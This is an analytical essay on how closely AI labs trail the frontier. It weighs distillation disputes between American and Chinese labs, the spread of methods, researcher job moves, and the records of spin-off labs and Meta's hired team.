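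Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training several times more compute-efficient overall, though it calls the evidence patchy. One open model, Olmo 3, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its training recipe. Gains on a single benchmark can be far larger, but a model tuned to a few tests tends to perform disappointingly on other tasks. Distillation also can't replace the long trial-and-error training that reasoning models need, and the leader can withhold its best model from customers to keep rivals from distilling it.

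Epoch guesses overall that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. It doubts that copying methods narrows the gap as much, because knowledge flows both ways, a new training run takes perhaps three months, and MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything.

It's possible to check whether these numbers add up to the lags that people observe. Suppose every lab learns every method at once. Compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, by Epoch's estimates. The 7.5-fold general progress in Mertens and colleagues comes to about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, they make the frontier's effective compute grow 14-fold a year, and a lab whose compute is smaller by a factor g is ln(g) / ln(14) years behind:

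| Compute disadvantage | Months behind |
|---|---|
| 2× | 3 |
| 3× | 5 |
| 10× | 10 |

If distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing power to a threefold one, the lag falls from ten months to five. Measured lags for Chinese and open-weight models average four to seven months. The match is partly luck, because the inputs are rough, but it shows that lags of this length can occur without researcher departures, provided that methods spread immediately.

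Distillation explains less about how labs overtake each other. Google passed GPT-5 within months, but a model trained on GPT-5's answers would have trouble doing so. To overtake another lab, a lab needs its own research and plenty of compute for it.

### DeepSeek as the test case

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published the weights and a description of the method. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 came 130 days after the first closed model to reach its level on one index. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵.

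Several public channels contributed here. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were possible, and DeepSeek had its own training method, GRPO, which it had published seven months before o1 appeared. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 of R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. The one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 79.8% for R1, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

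How much DeepSeek took from American models is in dispute. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that, starting in late 2024, DeepSeek distilled them to train V3 and R1, which is based on V3. The advisory's list of source models includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time. But most of the models on the list, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1 and could at most have been used to train later versions of DeepSeek's models.

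Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's share was small. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, lists Anthropic's counts as 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot, 13 million for MiniMax and, from a later disclosure, 28.8 million for Alibaba. These are minimum figures from the company that made the accusation. At 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, the rate Epoch uses for MiniMax, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion tokens from Claude. DeepSeek's own smaller Qwen models needed about 4 billion. Claude's outputs therefore seem unlikely to be the main source of DeepSeek's success, although DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI.

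### The dispute in late 2026

The dispute has since moved on to newer models. The September advisory named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their strategy. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By October, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese labs, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026). The article adds that none of these disclosures measure how much distillation contributes overall. In November, after a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

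China's commerce ministry rejects all this. It calls distillation a common practice that American firms also use on Chinese models, and has threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July it had argued that Chinese and American models are released too close together for copying to be the explanation, as quoted in Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

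The point about timing has some force. The advisory says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot released K3, too late to have shaped most of K3's training. There was still time to use the data in the final stages, where a modest amount of good data can make a difference. Labs can also move quickly; MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

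Some outside observers also think that the American side exaggerates the importance of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models give a useful head start on reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese labs' progress. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts a temporary setback if labs can no longer distill, mostly for independent labs without a big company's data. SCSP, which wants tougher action against distillation, concedes that benchmark data can't separate its effects from home-grown progress. SCSP reads Epoch's chart as showing that the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers grew from about three ECI points when R1 came out to about nine in November 2025, when several of the alleged distillation campaigns were under way. However much distillation helped, it did not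 make up for the rest of the American advantage that year.

The source of a distilled skill is also getting harder to trace. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers. Thinking Machines, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of Claude's abilities reached an American rival through a lab in Beijing. Thinking Machines found a public channel useful even though it had many people from OpenAI.

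### Fast leaks would leave the same pattern

The main objection to the compute view is that differences between developers would also be small if secrets leaked quickly. Suppose OpenAI finds a better way to train models and three rivals have it four months later. Each period in the regression by Mertens and colleagues lasts nine months to a year, so most of the gain would be counted as shared progress in the period effect, and very little would show up in OpenAI's developer effect.

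A follower with the same compute as the leader would fall behind if it discovered nothing and got every new method late. With efficiency improving 3.5-fold a year, it would need 1.4 times the leader's compute to match it after a three-month delay, 1.9 times after six months, and 3.5 times after a year. The standard error on OpenAI's effect alone corresponds to a factor of more than seven, so the regression could not reveal whether the follower relied entirely on leaks.

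The same objection applies to the lag calculation above, which assumed that methods spread immediately. Either papers and rediscovery or a steady stream of departures could make that nearly true. Epoch's analysis doesn't separate these explanations either, since it treats gossip, job changes and reconstruction from public information as one channel.

Small developer effects don't prove that leaks are fast. Three labs that shared nothing but were equally good at research would also have about the same average efficiency. The big differences among smaller models are harder to explain if secrets spread within months, and Mertens and colleagues take them as a sign that technology may diffuse more slowly than people assume. I would not give that too much weight, since Microsoft and Nvidia chose to work on small, efficient models and had strong teacher models to train them with, so their advantage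 may owe little to secrecy.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

The most useful data would be the dates on which each lab started using each important technique, published or not. If unpublished techniques reach rivals as quickly as published ones, papers can't be the main route. Researchers could then compare rivals that had just hired someone who knew the technique with rivals that hadn't, much as Singh and Agrawal did with patents. The labs have these records in their code and experiment logs but little reason to share them.

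Details of the copy would also help. Two teams that solve a problem separately will usually make different arbitrary choices, such as odd settings or the order of training stages, so a rival that reproduces the original lab's choices probably had inside information. A rival that skips the original lab's dead ends probably did too, since no paper or model output would have revealed them.

Crude comparisons between labs with different channels are already possible. Meta could recruit in California and had far more compute than Z.ai, yet by Epoch AI's scores, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5 a day before Meta's Muse Spark passed GPT-5. Muse Spark scored five points higher than GLM-5.1, but the timing still fits poorly with both the compute view and the view that people carry the lead away. Distillation might explain Z.ai's speed, but a single pair of companies can't show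 that it does.

Two recent changes may provide a better test. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards Anthropic introduced in October 2026 that make Claude's reasoning harder to extract. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, which the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If Chinese models have relied mainly on distillation, they should fall behind first in coding and tool use, the skills that the alleged campaigns targeted. A shortage of compute should hold them back more evenly across skills.

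It is too early to see either effect. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, only 64 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, but Moonshot had probably gathered most of the training data before the safeguards arrived. The models that Chinese labs train in 2027 will give better evidence.

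## The view that job moves favour the leading labs

Job moves can lengthen the top labs' leads if researchers mostly leave weaker labs for stronger ones. The stronger labs then gain what the others have learned, as well as the people most likely to make the next discovery. On this view, a spin-off lab is only a temporary loss because the leaders can hire its founders back.

### Which labs gain staff

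The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire also calculated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

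The data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and don't always update. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new, and the Meta figure covers the whole company. SignalFire also doesn't specify whether "eight times" compares the number of people who moved or each engineer's chance of moving. If it compares the number of people, and OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, an OpenAI engineer was less than three times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. SignalFire expected some imbalance, since Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team.

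All these labs lose staff more slowly than Silicon Valley's electronics firms did in the 1970s. A two-year retention rate of 80% means losing about 11% of staff a year, and OpenAI's 67% means losing about 18%. Saxenian found annual turnover of 35% at the electronics firms, which would leave only about 42% of staff after two years.

SignalFire (2026) published no new ratios for the labs. The most useful update is from Zeki Data, a British firm whose figures Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported. Zeki tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, also from public information. Its hiring ratios are far higher than the ones SignalFire published for engineers in 2025, which OODA Loop reported:

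| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire) | Researchers and engineers hired per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.7 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.1 | 3 |
| Google | 78% (DeepMind) | 1.2 (all of Google) | about 2 (DeepMind) |

(Zeki's figures are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026.)

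The two firms count different jobs, so the sizes of their figures aren't comparable, but both rank the companies in the same order. DeepMind's ratio has also fallen a long way, from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

Hires per departure depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. A company that loses 10% of its staff a year and doubles in size makes 11 hires for every departure. If it loses the same 10% but grows by 27%, as DeepMind does, it makes fewer than four. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. At those rates, Zeki's ratios of 22 hires per departure at Anthropic and 5.7 at OpenAI imply that Anthropic loses about 7% of these staff a year and OpenAI about 21%, which roughly matches SignalFire's retention figures. So Anthropic probably does retain people better than OpenAI, but by a factor of two or three rather than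 the nearly fourfold difference between the ratios.

DeepMind's growth also casts doubt on the claim that it has had a net loss of language-model specialists. According to Nolan, these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. But DeepMind hires about two people for each one it loses, so for every 100 departures it would have lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31.

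### How Thinking Machines lost its founders

Thinking Machines is the clearest case of a spin-off lab losing people to established companies. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for it in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta within months. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team.

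Meta kept hiring from Thinking Machines after Murati turned down its reported $1 billion offer for the company. By April it had hired five founding members, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), or seven by another count. In July Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, she said the role was taking a toll on her health, and days later she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI.

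Thinking Machines has been recruiting too. *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* describes a review of LinkedIn profiles, which found that the lab appeared to have hired more researchers from Meta than from any other company. A list of departing founders leaves out these replacements, who are less famous than the founders but may know more about recent work at a large lab.

### Moves between the established labs in 2026

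Anthropic gained some of the year's best-known recruits. Max Schwarzer, who had led the later training stages of o1 and o3 at OpenAI, joined in March. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, announced on 19 May that he was joining Anthropic's team for initial, large-scale training. The two moves that hurt Google most came in June (TMTPost, *三天内连失两位传奇*, 2026). On 18 June Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and co-lead of Google's Gemini models, announced he was going to OpenAI. The next day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced he was going to Anthropic. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed.

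In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to start a company, Discovery Loop. Google agreed to invest in it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), so the spin-off starts with Google as a shareholder.

Other moves fit the view less well. OpenAI kept neither of the Thinking Machines co-founders it had won back in January. Metz joined Meta in August (Axios, 2026), and Zoph joined Google DeepMind the same week (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026). Zoph had worked at Google for six years before first joining OpenAI. In September Tulloch reportedly left Meta for Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed the move when The Next Web published *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*.

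Anthropic then began losing people to OpenAI. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported in November that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had lost three key people in two weeks, and that its product head, Cat Wu, had gone to OpenAI. Thariq Shihipar, a former Claude Code engineer, announced the same move on 26 November, according to Sina's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026). Both worked on a product, so they may know less about Anthropic's training methods than Schwarzer knew about OpenAI's. But SignalFire's 8 to 1 ratio covers an earlier period, and nobody has published a figure for this autumn.

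### Deals that license the technology and hire the founders

Sometimes a large company hires most of a start-up's research team at once without buying the start-up. It offers jobs to the founders and many of their researchers, and pays for a licence to the start-up's technology, usually one that leaves the start-up free to license it to others. The start-up can use the fee to pay back its investors, and it continues under new management, often with a more modest business. Such a deal is usually faster than a takeover and may avoid a merger review, though regulators can still step in. Britain's competition authority treated one of these deals as a merger before clearing it.

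Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 brought it the co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June, and Google made one with Character.AI in August. Noam Shazeer had started Character.AI after Google refused to release a chatbot that he and Daniel De Freitas had built there. TMTPost puts the price of Google's deal at about $2.7 billion, which covered Shazeer's return, part of his team and a licence to Character.AI's technology. He left for OpenAI less than two years after returning to Google.

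Of the three deals, only Google's sent the founders back to the company they had left. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind but went to Microsoft, and Adept's chief executive, David Luan, had worked at OpenAI and Google before he went to Amazon. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has ever topped Epoch's index. The deals therefore better fit the claim that start-ups lose their people to companies with a lot of money and computing power, whether or not those companies lead. In June 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia hired the team behind another start-up, Essential AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

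### Why researchers go to the big labs

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kahn and Goldman point out that the established labs buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers, while Google makes its own. Young labs have the advantage that they can use nearly all their compute for research because they have few customers to serve, whereas a researcher at OpenAI has to compete with ChatGPT's users for chips. Compute can't fully explain the departures from Thinking Machines, since Weng left even though the lab had chip deals with both Nvidia and Google by April.

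Shares probably matter more. A founder's stake in a new lab could be worth billions or nothing, and nobody knows when the founder will be able to sell it. Google and Meta can pay in shares that staff can sell, sometimes within months. OpenAI and Anthropic may list on the stock market, and CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion. A $12 billion company has more room to multiply in value, so the big labs mainly offer less risk and an earlier payday. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". The shares could become less effective at keeping staff after the listings, when early employees can sell them and leave.

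Reputation helps because researchers want to work with people they respect. The Times of India's *OpenAI VP leaves hours after Sam Altman's Pentagon deal, joins Anthropic* reports that Schwarzer explained his move by saying many of the people he most trusted had already gone to Anthropic. Amodei said on a podcast in 2025 that some of his staff had turned down Meta's offers without even talking to Mark Zuckerberg (Fortune, 2025). A good hire can attract others, and colleagues may follow a researcher who leaves, as Jumper's did when he left DeepMind.

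The leading labs' models now help attract researchers. Vaswani (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Winning the People, and That Is the Real Race*, describes Karpathy's job as building a team that uses Claude to speed up training research. Weng's reported job at OpenAI is likewise to get AI systems to help build their successors. Anyone who wants to do that work will want the strongest models, including unreleased ones, and only a few labs have those. Axios also reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work, which gives them a reason to take a good offer now.

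Job moves have not always favoured the leading lab, though. OpenAI's models topped the index for most of the time from 2023 to mid-2026, yet SignalFire found engineers leaving it for Anthropic in large numbers. Those moves probably helped Anthropic catch up. Anthropic took first place in June 2026, so the same flow would now help it stay ahead.

### The gap among the leaders and the gap behind them

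The main objection to this view is that a researcher who moves from one leading lab to another doesn't help either lab get further ahead of the other for long. Axios describes the frontier labs as one "tightly connected ecosystem", whose members hire from the same small pool. Such moves can keep the gaps between the leading labs small while their lead over everyone else grows.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Lab A makes 12 useful discoveries a month, lab B makes 10 and a follower makes 4. Departing staff take three months to carry a discovery between A and B, and nine months to carry one between either of them and the follower. At any moment, A knows 36 things that B doesn't and B knows 30 that A doesn't, so A is 6 discoveries ahead of B. A also knows 108 of its own discoveries and 60 of B's that haven't reached the follower, while the follower has made 36 that haven't reached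 A, so A is 132 ahead of the follower.

Now suppose the leaders hire half of the follower's researchers, who bring their two discoveries a month with them. Once the effects have worked through, the gaps are:

| | Before | A and B split the recruits | A gets all the recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's advantage over B | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A's advantage over the follower | 132 | 165 | 168 |

The follower falls further behind in both cases, but the gap between the leaders stays the same only if they share the recruits, so the reply depends on no single lab winning most of them. The famous recruits of 2026 went to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports the reply. Zeki's data support it less. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, though another 21% went to Meta, a follower.

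Even with only 7% of its staff leaving each year, a lab as big as Anthropic loses enough people to leak any insight that many of its staff know. Its hiring advantage is more useful for bringing in what other labs know than for keeping its own knowledge from spreading.

So far there is little sign that job moves have widened the gap between the leading labs and the rest. If they had, the American followers should have suffered most, because they recruit from the same pool as the leaders. Kahn and Goldman note that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly don't. But xAI passed GPT-5's score before China's Z.ai did, and Meta passed it only a day after Z.ai. More compute, and in Meta's case heavy hiring from the leaders, may have made up for the people the two American labs lost.

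## What spin-off labs and hired-in teams have achieved

If departing researchers take a lab's lead with them, the companies they start or join should soon have models about as good as their old lab's. Among the spin-offs, Anthropic has overtaken its founders' old lab, and xAI has come within about two months of the frontier. The others are further behind or haven't released a model. Of the big companies that hired whole teams from outside, Meta is the clearest test of how much a company can gain by paying for talent.

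### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, who included much of the leadership of GPT-3, left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and was the last author of the GPT-3 paper, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Tom Brown was its first author. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute and data. The other founders included Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann.

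| Date | Money | Models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | |
| Dec 2021 | | Research model with 52 billion weights |
| Apr 2022 | $580 million, mostly from the people behind the crypto exchange FTX | |
| Summer 2022 | | First version of Claude, which Anthropic held back |
| Early 2023 | About $300 million from Google | |
| 14 Mar 2023 | | Claude goes on sale, the same day as GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | $450 million | |
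| Jul 2023 | | Claude 2 (ECI 119.4) |
| Sep–Oct 2023 | Up to $4 billion from Amazon and up to $2 billion from Google | |
| Feb 2024 | | Claude 3 Opus (ECI 126.9) |

The early models came quickly and cheaply. Anthropic had raised about $700 million when it finished the first Claude, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had published the scaling laws and most of the method behind GPT-3, but few rivals had people who had done that work.

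Anthropic took longer to catch up with GPT-4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude 2 took 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a fifth of GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, and Claude 2 scored 6.5 points lower. Amazon and Google then invested billions in Anthropic and gave it access to their data centres. Epoch has no compute figure for Claude 3 Opus, but its speculative estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months later, is about 30% above GPT-4's. Anthropic seems to have narrowly passed GPT-4 once it could train at GPT-4's scale.

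Anthropic's founders can't have brought GPT-4's recipe with them, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about 20 months after they left. Later recruits may have brought parts of it, though the best-known ones, Jan Leike and John Schulman, joined after Claude 3 Opus was released. Anthropic's rise is therefore stronger evidence that a good team can keep making discoveries at a new lab than it is evidence that secrets leak.

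OpenAI lost the leaders of its most important project, built GPT-4 without them, and then led the field for a year, which fits poorly with the view that departing researchers take a lab's lead with them. Anthropic's 84-day lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet began about three and a half years after the split. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest ECI score, at 174 on a refitted scale, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data.

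### Seven more spin-offs

In the table below, "months behind" is the time from when the frontier first reached a model's ECI score to that model's release. Epoch's scores for xAI and Mistral end in June 2026, and both companies have released newer models since. The figures for Inflection and Thinking Machines are rough guesses based on other tests.

| Lab | Founders came from | Founded | Raised | Best model | Months behind | State in late 2026 |
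|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft | Mar 2023 | About $42 billion | Grok 4.20, Feb 2026 | 2 | Part of SpaceX |
| Mistral | DeepMind, Meta | Apr 2023 | About €2.8 billion by Sept 2025 | Medium 3, May 2025 | 8 | Independent, with many open-weight models |
| Inflection | DeepMind, LinkedIn | 2022 | About $1.5 billion | Inflection-2.5, Mar 2024 | 12 or more | Small business; most of the original team went to Microsoft |
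| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI, Apple | June 2024 | At least $3 billion | None | – | No product |
| Thinking Machines | Mostly OpenAI | Feb 2025 | At least $2 billion | Inkling 2 Small, Nov 2026 | 8 or more | Sells model customisation; four co-founders have left |
| Ineffable Intelligence | DeepMind | Nov 2025 | $1.1 billion | None | – | Hiring |
| Discovery Loop | Google, DeepMind | Aug 2026 | Undisclosed | None | – | Just started |

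**xAI** had the most money by far. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with 11 others, and in 2024 the company equipped a Memphis data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months. It released Grok 3 in February 2025, less than two years after it was founded. Grok 3's ECI score was 139.1, compared with 137.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out ten days later. Epoch AI estimates that the two models took almost the same compute to train, 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 3 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, though Mertens and colleagues used a figure for GPT-4.5 that was ten times higher. On Epoch's estimates, xAI's team was already getting as much out of a large conventional training run as OpenAI's.

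But OpenAI already had o1, a reasoning model, at 142.7. In July 2025, Grok 4 tied the score of o1's successor, o3, 84 days after o3's release, and was less than a point below the best model at the time. Grok 4.20 was 68 days behind in February 2026. By then, half of xAI's 12 founders had left. xAI has never topped the index. In July 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54 on its own Intelligence Index, when the best model had 60 (*Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

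**Mistral** came close to the frontier with much less money than the leading labs. Arthur Mensch had worked on training efficiency at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model. In July 2024, 15 months after they started, Mistral Large 2 scored 1.7 points more than GPT-4 with about the same training compute. It was three and a half months behind the frontier, and Mistral had raised about €1.1 billion by then. The leaders soon moved on to reasoning models and larger training runs, and Mistral's lag more than doubled within a year. Its newest large model, Large 4, solved 50 of 69 problems in a test of writing faster code for AI chips, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63.

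**Inflection** failed in a different way. Its researchers built a decent model, but the company had no obvious way to pay for the next few. In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, it announced that Inflection-2.5 came close to GPT-4 on standard tests after training with 40% as much compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff.

It's too early to judge the two newest labs, and neither is trying to build a better Gemini. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ineffable wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards. Its founder, David Silver, specialises in reinforcement learning, and four of the six new "cofounders" also come from DeepMind. Jeff Dean started the other lab, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, according to *Four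 top Google AI researchers form new startup* (Kumar, 2026). Discovery Loop wants to automate scientific experiments and is also interested in using AI to build more powerful AI.

Safe Superintelligence has had more time, since Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in 2024. It planned from the start not to sell anything before it had built superintelligence. FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, notes that the lab has published no models, papers or products, and that a launch rumoured for August 2026 didn't happen. Its research could be excellent without appearing in any public ranking.

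### How far behind Thinking Machines is

In October 2026 FutureSearch listed Artificial Analysis index scores of 25 for Thinking Machines' Inkling and 26 for the smaller Inkling-Small, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) also gives 58 for that month's leader, Claude Opus 5.5. FutureSearch's figures were correct in October but are already out of date, because *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports a score of 31 for the new model and calls it far better than the earlier Inkling models.

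The gap between 31 and 58 is hard to convert into months, but the company's own test results allow a rough guess for coding and automated research. Inkling 2 Small beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 on three of six tests and lost on the other three. The frontier passed Kimi K3's ECI score on 5 March, eight months before Inkling 2 Small came out. The real lag is probably longer than eight months, because Thinking Machines chose these tests and the general index suggests that the model is weaker elsewhere.

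A shortage of compute doesn't fully explain the gap. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for each token, and the lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb, training compute is six times the product of those two numbers:

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than Epoch AI estimates for MiMo-V2.5-Pro (6.8 × 10²⁴), a model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. In October, its successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46 and Inkling scored 25. One comparison is weak evidence, since Xiaomi may have used more compute for the successor and had already released several models. Still, a team from OpenAI with $2 billion did worse than a phone company whose AI group has few people from the leading American labs.

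Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports that Thinking Machines admits its Inkling model isn't the best available and built it for companies to fine-tune. That is a sensible business for a lab that can't outspend OpenAI, but it makes Inkling a poor measure of what the founders knew when they left.

FutureSearch doesn't expect the younger labs to catch up soon. Its median date for a frontier model from Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers started in 2024, is October 2031, and it gives a 10% chance of one by June 2028. The median for Ineffable is 2036. FutureSearch thinks Discovery Loop may never have a frontier model, and is also doubtful about AMI Labs, which the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun started and which has raised about $1 billion.

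These forecasts seem reasonable for labs with other goals but too pessimistic for one that competes directly. Anthropic took three years to reach the top, and xAI took two years and four months to match o3, while a median forecast of 2036 gives Ineffable more than ten years. FutureSearch moved nearly all its dates back because of the established labs' resources, so if it has overestimated that obstacle, those forecasts will all be too late.

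### The success rate

With Anthropic, that makes eight spin-offs. One has topped the ECI, and two have come within three months of the frontier. Whether that is a good record depends on which labs belong in the count:

| Labs in the count | Number | Topped the ECI | Came within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 8 | 1 (13%) | 2 (25%) |
| Only those at least three years old | 4 | 1 (25%) | 2 (50%) |
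| Those four plus Adept, Character.AI and Cohere | 7 | 1 (14%) | 2 (29%) |

The second row is fairer than the first because Anthropic would have counted as a failure after two years. The third row adds older start-ups that also trained large models and were founded by former Google and OpenAI researchers. The choice of threshold also matters, since Mistral Large 2 missed the three-month cutoff by about two weeks.

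Two of the seven labs succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 71% for the true success rate. Spin-offs can reach the frontier, but seven cases are too few to show whether this is rare or common. The sample probably overstates their success rate, since it includes only labs prominent enough to raise a lot of money and omits groups that left and failed to raise any. Reaching the frontier also costs more now. Mistral got within four months of it in 2024 with a billion euros, but a similar sum would not get a lab nearly as close today.

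### Meta's hired team

Meta already had money, chips and a large research group, so it is a better test of what hiring adds. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, which developers found weaker than the advertised scores suggested. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular ranking based on users' votes. It also postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the series.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A memo at the end of the month named 11 other recruits, seven of them from OpenAI. One of the seven, Shengjia Zhao, became the group's chief scientist. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026.

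Epoch AI's scores show how Meta did before and after:

| Model | Released | ECI score | Points below the best | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 133.0 | 11.9 | 7 |
| Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | 154.6 | 3.3 | 4 |

Meta's Muse Spark came nine months after the hiring and matched the level OpenAI had reached four months earlier, in December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro. That looks like a success for buying talent. Meta gained 21.5 points in a year, while the frontier gained 13.

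The first row of the table slightly weakens the case that the new team helped Meta catch up. Meta was only a month behind in July 2024, with its old team. Llama 4 was a low point, and when a company measures progress from a low point, whatever it did next will usually seem to have worked.

Reasoning accounts for a good part of the jump too. Llama 4 Maverick wasn't a reasoning model, and Muse Spark is. DeepSeek-V3 had the same score as Maverick, 133.0. Less than a month later, DeepSeek turned it into the reasoning model R1, which scored 139.7. If Meta could have gained the same 6.7 points from DeepSeek's published method, that would cover most of the 8.5 points by which it narrowed the gap. The new team, the extra compute and everything else would then account for less than two points.

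That calculation is somewhat unfair to the new team, because keeping pace with the frontier was already an improvement. The old team had gained only four points between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. (Maverick also took about a seventeenth of the compute that Llama 3.1 405B did, so the old team had become much more efficient, just not at the frontier.)

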